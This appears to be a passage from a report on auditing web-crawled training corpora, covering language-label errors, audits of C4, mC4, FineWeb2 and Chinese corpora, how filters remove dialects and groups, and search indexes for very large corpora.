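In the example, the observed share is 0.01095%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.01% leaves 0.00095%, and dividing by 0.9499 gives the correct share, 0.001%, or 10,000 pages in a billion.

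The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the auditor uses a rate of 0.009% instead of 0.01%, the estimate doubles to about 20,500 pages, and at 0.011% it falls to about minus 500. To measure the rate to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to find nearly 400 false positives, which means checking almost four million pages in other languages by hand.

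The false-positive rate also depends on the text being classified. The improved version of GlotLID had an average false-positive rate of 0.0003% on held-out text from its own sources, but 0.03% on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the example, the small language's label would have a precision of 76% at the first rate and 3% at the second. Neither rate applies to a web crawl, because the rate for each language depends on which other languages are present and in what proportions. A classifier that often mislabels English as Nigerian Pidgin will have a much higher false-positive rate for Pidgin on the web than on a test set where English is one of 200 languages.

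Checking pages that already have the label takes much less work. An auditor could draw 400 of the 109,500 pages at random and ask a speaker of the language to check which ones are labelled correctly. About 35 would be, which puts the precision somewhere between 6% and 11.5%. The true share is the observed share times the precision, divided by the recall, so the estimate would be between about 7,000 and 13,000 pages. This range is still wide, but it is a better estimate than one based on a false-positive rate measured on millions of pages. The auditor needs the labelled pages, though, and only the developer has them if the corpus is closed.

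### What people found when they checked the labels

Caswell and colleagues ran a classifier for 224 languages over about 100 billion web documents. The classifier had a median F1 of 96.8% on held-out test data. For some of the resulting corpora, mostly in smaller languages, people who spoke the language or a closely related one judged between 100 and 1,000 sentences. In the median of these corpora, only 5.5% of sentences were in the right language.

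The errors were often strange. Half of the corpus labeled Oromo consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess" and "essa" are common character sequences in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Most of the corpus labeled Chechen was Russian with a space between every letter. The corpus labeled Cherokee contained English words that people had spelled with Cherokee characters for decoration. A quirk that affects one page in 100,000 yields a million pages in a crawl of 100 billion, so a very large corpus can still contain almost nothing in its supposed language.

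Filtering with a word list improved some of these corpora. When Caswell's team dropped every sentence in which fewer than 20% of the words were on a list of known Oromo words, the share of real Oromo rose from 5% to 78%. With the same method, Swiss German stayed at 2%. A larger neural classifier raised the median share of correct sentences to 71.2%, but Swiss German reached only 16%.

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked five public corpora that other researchers were already using. OSCAR and mC4 contain text in one language at a time, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with their translations. Fifty-one volunteers sorted up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language samples. The table gives the shares of text that was in the wrong language or wasn't language at all.

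| Corpus | Language samples checked | Wrong language, average over languages | Wrong language, weighted by size | Not language, average over languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 31.4% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 6.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| mC4 | 48 | 16.0% | 2.3% | 11.4% |

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no usable sentences, and 87 were less than half usable, though in the paired corpora unusable sentences include bad translations. Much of the text labeled Shona (spoken in Zimbabwe) in mC4 was Kinyarwanda (spoken in Rwanda), and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi (spoken in Ghana). CLD3, the classifier used for mC4, supports neither Kinyarwanda nor Twi.

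Few people had noticed the mislabelling because eight large languages, all with nearly perfect text, made up 63% of mC4's sentences. English alone made up 36%. Weighted by size, about 93% of mC4 was usable text in the labelled language and only 2.3% was in the wrong language, even though the labels for several small languages were mostly wrong.

These figures don't describe a typical language, since Kreutzer's team chose the smallest samples in each corpus and any they had a proficient speaker for. With only 100 lines, a result of 50% could be off by ten points either way. But the team asked volunteers to be lenient, so the real quality was probably no better than the figures suggest.

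Chinese researchers found a similar problem in Uyghur, which has about ten million speakers and is written in a form of Arabic script, as is Kazakh in China. *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) sorted the Uyghur parts of OSCAR and CulturaX by source website and found that 33% of OSCAR's Uyghur text and 16% of CulturaX's was Kazakh or Arabic. (The paper's introduction gives up to 34% for CulturaX, but the detailed audit and the table of dataset sizes support 16%.) Removing the wrong text reduced OSCAR's Uyghur from 220 MB to 146 MB, so the label had overstated the amount of Uyghur by about half.

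Caswell and colleagues had already found the likely cause in their own crawl. Most of the text labeled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, and their classifier had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic. Zhang's method avoids classifiers, but it worked because the Uyghur text in CulturaX came from only 654 websites and the corpus kept each document's URL. To use it on a closed corpus, an outsider would need at least a list of domains, which frontier developers have so far left out of their public summaries.

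The most encouraging result comes from GlotCC, a corpus with 1,275 language labels, each specifying a language and a script. Kargaran and colleagues checked 20 pages for each of 653 randomly chosen labels, or all the pages if there were fewer. On average, 93% of the text was in the right language, and the median was 100%. They also used stricter filters than earlier corpus builders had, for example removing pages if at least 60% of the lines had a different label from the page as a whole.

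The audit is weaker evidence than the average suggests. The auditors were checking their own corpus, and for languages they couldn't read, they relied on clues such as web addresses, contact details and the language code in a page's markup. They left out any language they still couldn't identify, and those labels may well have been among the worst. Even a label with a perfect score on 20 pages could have one page in seven wrong. GlotCC also has fewer than ten documents for 566 of its 1,275 labels. The strict filters may have removed a lot of text, although the corpus covers only one full Common Crawl release and parts of two others.

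### What newer classifiers have improved

Until recently, most classifiers were tested on clean text, such as professional translations of Wikipedia sentences. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight widely used classifiers on 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 languages and varieties, labelled by speakers of those languages. GlotLID had an average F1 of 96.5% on the Wikipedia translations, for the languages it covers, but 68.6% on the web lines. The best score on the web lines was 79.3%, from CLD2, an older Google classifier that covers only 68 of the 109 languages. No classifier scored above 75% on all six test sets in the paper.

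Even this test is probably too easy, because it leaves out pages that every existing classifier the team used had missed. The team relied on those classifiers to find pages for people to label, since a speaker of a small language could read random web pages for days without finding one in that language.

Large language models weren't better than the classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 of 91.8%, against 93.5% for GlotLID, on 76 languages that nearly all the classifiers cover, and 66.6% against 90.6% on a set of African languages. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but running any large model over billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

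The clearest improvements since then are for particular groups of languages. Researchers on HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual corpora, found that half of the "Bosnian" in HPLT 3.0 was Serbian. Serbs write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the project's classifier, OpenLID-v2, had a label only for Serbian in Cyrillic. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) added a label for Serbian in Latin script and a "not a language" label for noise.

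They tested the change on text from Twitter users. Precision for Bosnian rose from 17% to 37%, and the share of other users whose text was labeled Bosnian fell from 80% to 23%. The new classifier identified 31% of the Serbian users, while the old one had identified none. The new classifier was better, but most of its "Bosnian" labels were still wrong. The test included only 21 Bosnian users, so the exact figures are uncertain.

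The HPLT project kept a language label in HPLT 4.0 only if two classifiers, OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, agreed on it. This rule gave the lowest false-positive rate on general tests, but it can remove almost all the text in a language. The classifiers never agreed on the Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, so the rule would have discarded all of their text. On a test of languages from Italy, the rule raised precision from about 97% to 98.5% but removed 45% of the Venetian samples. A developer using it would report more accurate labels but keep less text in some languages.

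Among the Scandinavian languages, Swedish was already easy to identify, with precision and recall of about 96% or more in one demanding test. The two written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, are still the most easily confused, and Fedorova and colleagues recommend a separate classifier to tell them apart.

*What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes UniLID, a method for identifying languages with little training data. For each language, UniLID keeps a table of how often each word piece occurs. It labels a text with the language whose table makes the text most probable. Developers can add a language without retraining the others. With five training examples for each of 235 languages, UniLID labelled 69% of test texts correctly, compared with 10.5% for fastText.

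UniLID also distinguishes national varieties better than fastText does. On data from a 2024 shared task, in which teams tested their programs on the same texts, its average F1 across 14 varieties was 0.72, against fastText's 0.53. It beat the organisers' baseline for varieties of English, Spanish and Portuguese, but did worse for French and for the group that includes Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian. A corrected version of UniLID raised the average F1 for languages with fewer than 500 training examples from 0.60 to 0.78, though the test text came from the same collection as its training text. On the CommonLID web lines, its accuracy was 86%.

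Newer classifiers don't change the labels on existing corpora. To benefit, a developer that labelled its data in 2024 would have to run a newer classifier over the raw text, including the text it discarded under the old labels.

### When the label is right but the coverage is misleading

Some texts have no single correct label. In the CommonLID project, at least two people labelled each of 67,625 lines, and 2,137 of them received conflicting labels. More than half of the conflicts, 1,218, were between kinds of Arabic, such as Egyptian Arabic and the standard written form. A Norwegian speaker who rechecked a set of Nynorsk test samples for Fedorova and colleagues found that 40% were also valid Bokmål. The problem is worst for short texts, since a name or a date may be correct in several languages.

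Classifier builders can avoid such conflicts by merging labels, as OpenLID-v3 does by combining eight Arabic dialects into one label. Measured accuracy then improves because the task is easier, but the label "Arabic" no longer shows whether a corpus contains any Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. An auditor comparing two developers' Arabic shares would first have to confirm that both labels cover the same varieties.

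Test sets contain errors of this kind too. In one benchmark, four of the seven translations labelled as Occitan, a language of southern France, were in Francoprovençal, a different language that wasn't on OpenLID-v2's list. OpenLID-v2 labelled 31% of the benchmark's "Occitan" samples as Ligurian. That label was also wrong, but the result looked like a failure to recognise Occitan when many of the samples weren't in Occitan.

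Many people switch between languages, such as English and Tagalog, within a sentence, and one label can't describe the result. Corpus builders often treat such text as noise. Caswell and colleagues kept only sentences whose label matched the most common label in the document, and Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that GlotCC's filters leave it with less mixed-language text. A corpus can therefore have a substantial share of Tagalog and still contain very little of the mixed Tagalog and English that many Filipinos write online.

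Much of the online text in many small languages is religious. Websites that GlotCC's builders classed as religious supply about 44% of the documents for languages with 10 to 99 documents, and about 43% for those with fewer than ten. The builders identified these sites from a list of popular religious web addresses, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses' jw.org, so they will have missed some. Classifiers may make the imbalance worse. GlotLID's training data for many small languages was mostly Bible translations, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to select religious text from the web. In their tests, it had an F1 of 93% on Bible text, compared with 68.6% on web lines. Everyday writing in the same language is more likely to get another label or none, which leaves it out of both the corpus and the count.

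Machine translation is harder to detect because the label is correct. If a hotel-booking site machine-translates its pages into Swahili, a perfect classifier will label them Swahili, and they will raise Swahili's share just as synthetic data does. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't estimate how much of their five corpora came from machines, which they called an important gap. HPLT's annotators did have a category for unnatural language. Of 402 documents labelled Bokmål, they confirmed 304 as Bokmål and found five that appeared to be in other languages. Most of the rest were pornography, unnatural language or web debris, which together made up nearly a quarter of the sample.

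Kreutzer's team calls the result of such errors "representation washing". A corpus that lists a hundred small languages gives the impression of progress, and researchers may turn to other problems while speakers of those languages still have little usable text. Similarly, a developer's claim that its data covers Breton could be true because of ten Bible chapters, a machine-translated online shop or a few pages that Breton speakers wrote, and outsiders can't tell which from the language label alone.

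### An error table for each language

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that builders who can't clean a corpus should at least publish a quality score for each language. A developer's statement about its training data would be more useful if it combined the classifier's count with a check by people. The figures below are invented, except those in the last row, which are for the small language in the earlier example.

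| Label | Share according to the classifier | Pages correct out of 400 checked | Recall | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, all varieties | 2.1% | 396 | 97% | 2.1% |
| Bosnian, Latin script | 0.020% | 160 | 80% | 0.010% |
| Small language | 0.011% | 35 | 95% | 0.001% |

The corrected share is the classifier's share times the fraction of checked pages that were labeled correctly, divided by the recall. For Arabic, it hardly differs from the classifier's figure, so the developer's original statement would still be accurate. For Bosnian, it is half the classifier's figure, and for the small language about a tenth. The usual summary only lists languages, so a reader would have no reason to trust the Arabic entry more than the other two.

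Such a table would also make the developer's claim easier to disprove. A regulator that obtained the corpus could draw another 400 pages labeled Bosnian and compare the result with the developer's 160. If it found 60, chance couldn't explain the difference. Without the table, the developer could blame any discrepancy on the software. The table would need to name the classifier, its version and its threshold, and define each label clearly enough to show, for example, whether "Arabic" includes the dialects.

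The checks should use the final, filtered corpus because filtering changes the proportion of mislabelled pages. A filter that removes badly formed Bosnian might remove a larger or smaller share of the Serbian pages mislabelled as Bosnian than of the real Bosnian pages. If developers sample the "Bosnian" pages more heavily in training, they also sample the mislabelled Serbian more heavily.

The cost would be modest for a frontier developer. Kreutzer's volunteers took from less than two minutes to two hours to check 100 lines, depending on the language and the quality of the text. At the slowest rate, checking 400 lines in each of 100 languages would take 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of one person's work. In a sample from CCAligned, volunteers who didn't speak the languages agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable. Non-speakers could therefore spot a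 corpus full of garbage, but they couldn't distinguish Bosnian from Serbian, so the developer would have to pay some speakers of small languages.

The recall column is the least reliable. Measuring recall requires a collection of text that is known to be in the language and was chosen without a classifier, and for many small languages the only such collection is the Bible. If the classifier does better on Bible verses than on ordinary web pages, the stated recall will be too high and the corrected share too low. A developer could instead ask speakers for the addresses of sites in their language, as Common Crawl does, and count how many of the pages its classifier labels correctly. If it couldn't do that, it could publish only the number of correctly labelled pages in the corpus, which doesn't require estimating recall. That number would also be more useful to a Breton speaker than the share,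 because it shows how much Breton the model had to learn from.

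## Audits of open corpora built from Common Crawl

Only someone who has the corpus can check a label by reading a few hundred pages. Anyone with enough disk space can download an open corpus, and researchers have audited many, most of them built largely or wholly from Common Crawl. Developers of closed models also draw on Common Crawl, but these audits may not be a reliable guide to what frontier models learned from.

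### How many documents an auditor has to read

An auditor can check even a very large corpus by sampling it at random. If a share p of n randomly drawn documents has some property, the share in the whole corpus will be within about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) of p 19 times in 20. With 1,000 documents and a share of 50%, this margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about three percentage points. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so China's 4,000-item check works equally well on corpora of any size.

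Rare languages need much larger samples. If a language makes up one document in 100,000, the chance that n random draws all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, so an auditor needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measuring its share to within a tenth would take nearly 400 finds, as with false positives, or about 38 million draws. The same problem affects text about some groups of people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), a study of how filters treat text about different genders and regions, started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. Seven of the United Nations' 17 world regions had fewer than 50 usable sentences each, and the study left them out of its main analysis.

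The formula also assumes that the auditor draws each document independently. Large corpora come in thousands of files, and downloading a few whole files is much easier than picking documents from all of them. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a few whole files from each of four very large corpora to measure how much African American English the corpora contain. For RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection of Common Crawl text, it examined 176 million documents and estimated the share at 0.18%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. With that many independent draws, the margin would have been about a hundred times smaller. The margin is probably wider because documents in the same file resemble each other, so the number of files matters more than the number of documents.

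A random sample of documents also gives a poor estimate of token shares if a few documents are extremely long. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that the longest document in The Pile, an open corpus assembled from 22 sources, was a social science encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. It is as long as about 20,000 average documents from the corpus, but a random sample of documents would almost certainly miss it. An auditor can instead pick random positions in the text and take the document at each one, so that a document's chance of selection is proportional to its length.

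### Common Crawl's selection and C4

Every corpus derived from Common Crawl inherits its choices about which pages to archive. Stefan Baack, who wrote the Mozilla Foundation's 2024 report on 47 language models, interviewed Common Crawl's staff about those choices. He concluded that its link-based ranking makes communities with little presence online less likely to appear in the archive. He also found that Common Crawl deliberately leaves in hate speech and other harmful material so that researchers can study it. This leaves filtering to whoever uses the data, and Baack criticised many model builders for relying on crude automated filters.

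Site owners also affect which pages Common Crawl collects. According to The Atlantic, by late 2025 more of the top 1,000 websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler than blocked any other bot. Newer crawls may therefore have less text from large publishers than older ones do.

The best-known audit of a derived corpus is by Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, whose estimates of C4's age and location appeared in the example datasheet above. They published C4 at three stages of filtering, which let them see what the filters had removed:

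| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pages identified as English, with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After all filters except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

C4's builders discarded any document containing a word from the blocklist, which was originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the discarded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Longer documents have more chances to include a listed word, which probably explains most of the difference. An auditor who counted only documents would have greatly underestimated the blocklist's effect.

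Most of the discarded text was not pornography. Dodge's team sorted 100,000 discarded documents into 50 groups by topic, and the 16 largely sexual groups held 31% of them. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The team read 50 discarded documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

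"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" used an existing dialect classifier, trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race and ethnicity, to measure whose English C4's blocklist removed. By the classifier's labels, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the final corpus, 97.8% of documents were labelled white-aligned English and 0.07% African American English. Deas and colleagues later ran the same classifier on C4 with and without the blocklist, and their counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the African American English documents, not 42%.

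Both figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers who had studied linguistics to check texts that it had labelled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier gave that label a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those where the probability was over 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Half of the texts with features of the dialect seemed unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some were corporate social media posts imitating it. The true share of African American English in C4 is therefore probably well below 0.07%, and the share written by people who speak it is lower still.

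The audit's country figures are limited by sampling error, and also because a server can be far from the writer. From 175,000 random pages, Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% came from servers in the United States. The sample had about 3,000 pages from India (3.4% of the American count) but only 27 from Nigeria (0.03%). Chance alone could have put the Nigerian count anywhere from roughly 18 to 39. The finding that Nigeria hosts almost none of C4 is secure, but a comparison between Nigeria and Pakistan, which had about 54 pages, is less so.

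Google Patents contributed more tokens to C4 than any other site. Patent offices abroad often require filings in their own language, and Google machine-translates these into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from such offices. A count of languages in C4 would therefore record some machine-translated text, such as patents from Japan, as English.

### Ten corpora measured in the same way

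Dodge's team audited one corpus. To get figures they could compare across corpora, Elazar and colleagues ran the same 16 analyses on ten, totaling more than 35 terabytes. Their tools need a single powerful computer for counting and a cluster of machines for searching. The counting program splits a corpus into pieces, counts each piece and adds up the results. The counts are exact when there are few possible values, as with document lengths. When there are many, as with ten-word phrases, the program saves memory by converting each phrase to a short code. Two phrases can occasionally get the same code, which makes some counts slightly too high.

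C4's largest site was the New York Times when measured by pages, with less than 0.05% of the total, but Google Patents when measured by tokens. C4 draws on 15.7 million domains. Half of them supplied fewer than about 1,000 tokens each, while the top 1% supplied more than 137,000 each. A list of the largest domains, which the EU requires in its public summary, would therefore omit the sources of much of such a corpus.

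The share of duplicates varied much more. C4's builders had removed exact copies, and the audit found none. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. So were over 60% of those in The Pile, whose builders had repeated some sources on purpose. One notice about registering for a website appeared 1.8 million times in OSCAR. The shares of languages or topics depend on whether the auditor counts every copy or only distinct documents. Counting every copy correctly describes what a model trains on, provided the developer doesn't remove duplicates later.

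Two of the ten corpora, RedPajama and C4, have nearly the same number of domains, and their token counts per domain match to within 1%, probably because RedPajama includes a copy of C4. Similarity between two open corpora may therefore come from shared files rather than a general tendency for web corpora to turn out alike.

### Whose pages the quality filters remove

C4's blocklist is an old and crude filter, and later builders mostly replaced such lists with classifiers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tests these classifiers on the work of identifiable groups. It uses 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, and determines each site's topic and country, and its owner's occupation, from the description on that page. It then runs ten filters, including close copies of those used for GPT-3, Llama and C4, on another page from each site.

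A neutral filter that removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove about 10% of each group's pages. The copy of GPT-3's filter, whose reference collection also included pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. When Lucy's team kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages remained. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

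The choice of reference texts explains much of this pattern. Filters trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia link to gave high scores to news sites, while those trained on Wikipedia itself favoured science and entertainment. Two filters based on the same Wikipedia text could also disagree, because one compared that text with ordinary web pages and the other measured how well a model of Wikipedia's prose could predict a page. Outsiders can therefore learn little about which pages a developer kept from a statement that it "filtered for quality", even if the developer names the reference texts.

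The language filter CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained many foreign names, which led the software to misclassify them, and others had the same text in English and Chinese. Asian sites still got the lowest scores from all the language filters after Lucy's team controlled for topic and length. So a corpus can lose much of the English written in Asia at a step meant only to remove other languages.

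Nearly all the filters removed fewer pages by individuals than by organisations, although Lucy's team had predicted that they would favour organisations, which can afford editors. Companies' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The team also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores its pages received. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier found such a link within the United States, where GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to high-school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

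Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on African American English, and 13 of them were more likely to remove it than white-aligned English. This is not conclusive, because the team chose test texts that the same classifier had given at least an 80% probability of being African American English. In C4, the native speakers had found features of the dialect in less than a third of the texts at that level. If the same was true of the test texts, which came from RedPajama-v2, some filters may have been removing keyword lists. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as a reference, which fits this explanation, since Lucy and colleagues found that such filters favor pages about music. In a second test on recorded conversations, tweets and song lyrics, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other two. However, few transcripts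 of natural speech are on the web, so lenient filters would not add many to a corpus.

Both teams tested each filter separately. Developers apply several in sequence, and the losses from one filter could overlap with those from the next or add to them.

### Chinese web text in 2026

Chinese corpora are an extreme example of how much builders' choices matter. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for "pollution", which they define as text from pornography, gambling, gaming and video sites, plus incoherent phrases. A fixed list of keywords goes out of date quickly because such sites keep changing their vocabulary, so the team used the method developers use to build tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours.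 A phrase that appears on millions of spam pages therefore becomes one long token, which the team can find without knowing the phrase in advance.

For each corpus, the team built a tokenizer from a small part of the text and counted the tokens. A language model then used web search results to assign each token to a category, and it agreed with experts' labels 97% of the time. In a test on 0.25% of a corpus, the method recovered 77% of the tokens found in the full corpus and estimated the category shares with a relative error of about 4%, in less than a hundredth of the time the full corpus took.

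The table gives some of the results. The percentages are shares of tokens with at least three Chinese characters.

| Chinese text in | Origin | Polluted | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Common Crawl, lightly processed | 83.4% | Adult, 76.1% |
| mC4 | Common Crawl | 25.4% | Gambling, 23.2% |
| CulturaX | mC4 and OSCAR, cleaned further | 3.4% | Gambling, 2.5% |
| ChineseWebText | Common Crawl | 2.4% | Incoherent, 1.7% |
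| MAP-CC, web portion | Common Crawl | 0.7% | Incoherent, 0.4% |
| ChineseWebText, cleaner part | The highest-scoring pages of ChineseWebText | 0.5% | Incoherent, 0.4% |

The measure leaves out words of one or two characters, which make up most ordinary Chinese vocabulary, so these figures are not shares of all the Chinese text. It also favours fixed phrases, which spam pages repeat many times. The team read each corpus from the beginning instead of sampling at random. On Common Crawl data this was almost as accurate and 22 times as fast, but it could mislead in a corpus sorted by site or date. The differences in the table are still far too large for these weaknesses to explain.

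Raw Common Crawl was more polluted than most of the corpora. The polluted share of long tokens in its Chinese text was 35% in February 2021, 63% in February 2023, 35% in February 2024 and 80% in February 2026. A developer who promised a corpus representative of the Chinese pages in the 2026 crawl would have to train on a great deal of pornographic advertising. Nearly all developers would rightly filter it out, which would make their text more useful but less representative of the crawl. An outsider would need to know how they had filtered it to tell what the remaining text represented.

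### An AI agent's audit of Slovak

FineWeb2's builders used one set of processing steps for more than a thousand languages and asked users to check the languages they know. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) checked the Slovak portion, which has 26.5 million documents in a language with about five million speakers. They gave an AI agent tools for running counts over the whole portion and let it read up to 300 documents per run. They didn't tell it which kinds of defect to look for. For each problem it reported, the agent had to write a rule that picks out the affected documents, and a native speaker then judged a sample without knowing where each document came from.

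Across three runs the agent reported seven such rules. The largest matched 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the total, from a network of machine-generated pages hosted on two of Google's free domains. These pages averaged 1,011 words, against 438 for the whole corpus, so they made up 12.3% of all the words. Three language classifiers agreed that 87% of them were Slovak, and most would have passed even stricter filters than FineWeb2's, so an auditor checking only the labels would have found very little wrong with them. But the native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective, compared with 2 of 25 drawn at random from the corpus.

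The native speaker confirmed six of the seven rules. The seventh, for supposed machine translations, failed because only one page in 14 was defective. One person made all the judgements, and most rules had fewer than 20 labelled documents, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

The agent was not better than simple sampling at finding defects. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same AI model, without tools, 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule. The best of the four rules they tried, taking documents with low language scores, produced four confirmed selectors for $1.03, while each agent run produced two or three for $2.21 to $2.84. A random sample of 300 would have contained about 16 pages from the large network, but it would usually have missed the Czech pages that the agent found under the Slovak label, since the selector for those pages covered only 0.12% of documents. The agent's main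 advantage was that it measured how common each problem was in the full corpus and left behind a test that anyone can rerun. Together, the tests take less than a second because they use information that FineWeb2's builders and others had already computed for each document.

Developers may already have trained on these pages. FineWeb2 supplied the text for most of the languages in Apertus 1.5, so that model's Slovak training data may include some of these pages, although the Swiss institute filtered the text further.

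### Searching trillions of tokens

Sampling is a poor way to find an exact phrase that occurs a few dozen times in a corpus. An auditor instead needs a search index, a data structure that finds text without scanning the whole corpus.

Elazar and colleagues used an inverted index, like the one at the back of a book. For every word it lists the documents containing that word, so a search for two words only has to compare two lists. Another design, the suffix array, suits long phrases better. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

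1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

All the places where "the" occurs are next to each other, at entries 4 and 5, so the program finds the first and last of them to get a count of two. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings, which is why a search over a trillion tokens can take a fraction of a second. The list stores only positions, not copies of the text. At five bytes per position and two per token, the list and the text together take about seven terabytes for a trillion tokens.

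Jiacheng Liu and colleagues used this design for infini-gram, their 2024 search engine for training corpora. A later version, infini-gram mini, uses a compressed index, but Zhang and colleagues still cite a figure of 99 days to index 83 terabytes on a machine with 128 processor cores. At that rate, indexing one monthly Common Crawl, which they say contains about 20 terabytes of text, would take more than three weeks.

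Such an index can count exactly how often a string occurs and, if the corpus includes web addresses, show where. It can't directly count languages, dialects, topics or authors, because none of these is a string. An auditor could estimate the amount of a language from a word found only in that language. Suppose a common Swahili word makes up 0.5% of ordinary Swahili text and occurs 5 million times in a corpus. The corpus would then have about 1 billion words of Swahili (5 million / 0.005). This method doesn't need a language classifier, but the word may be more common in Bible translations than in news, and a copied page would count each time it appeared. Comparing estimates from several words would expose some of these errors.

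A search that returns nothing is also weak evidence that a text is absent from the corpus. The text may be spelled differently, or an extraction program may have broken a line in the middle of the phrase. The search tool can also be wrong. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the search page on Common Crawl's website showed no entries for some publishers that had asked for removal, although their pages were still in the archives. An auditor checking whether a site is in the data should therefore search the downloaded files.

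### Whether open audits can stand in for closed ones

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), most developers include a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl. Many also use the same kinds of filters. If web corpora built this way are all much alike, outsiders could reasonably audit C4 or FineWeb2 instead of a frontier model's closed corpus.

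The open corpora themselves are a test of this argument, since they share an archive and differ only in what their builders did with it. They fail the test badly. Among six corpora made entirely from Common Crawl, Deas and colleagues measured these shares of documents labelled as African American English:

| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
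| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

The highest share is 200 times the lowest, or 18 times if we exclude FineWeb-Edu, whose builders wanted only educational text. Anyone who used RefinedWeb to estimate the share in DCLM-Baseline would be wrong by a factor of about twelve, even though DCLM-Baseline's builders began with a reproduction of RefinedWeb's filters. They then removed duplicates and applied a quality classifier, and a closed developer could take similar ordinary steps without mentioning them.

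The Chinese corpora differ even more from one another, despite their common ancestry. CulturaX combines mC4 and OSCAR, but its polluted share is 3.4%, compared with 25.4% and 83.4% for its two sources. Zhang and colleagues found that 96% of the polluted tokens across 11 corpora appeared in only one corpus. An audit of one corpus would therefore give a poor list of the phrases to look for in another.

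The date of the crawl can matter as much as the filtering. A network of machine-generated Slovak pages was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of FineWeb2's Slovak text from one crawl in early 2023. The polluted share of Chinese text more than doubled between the February crawls of 2025 and 2026. Most providers don't name the crawls they used, so an outsider can't tell which of these figures would apply to a given model.

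The direction of a bias found in open corpora carries over to frontier developers' data better than its size does. All the corpora that Deas's team examined had very little African American English, and most of the filters they and Lucy's team tested treated some groups' text worse than others'. A frontier developer that relied on similar data and filters would probably have the same problem unless it had tried to avoid it. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask developers for figures on African American English or on English from Asia, and some reason to doubt claims of broad coverage made without them. The audits are not evidence that such a claim is false, since a developer could have noticed the same studies, licensed more text from the groups concerned and raised its weight in training. Deas's team notes that it had no access to the data for GPT-4o or Llama 3.

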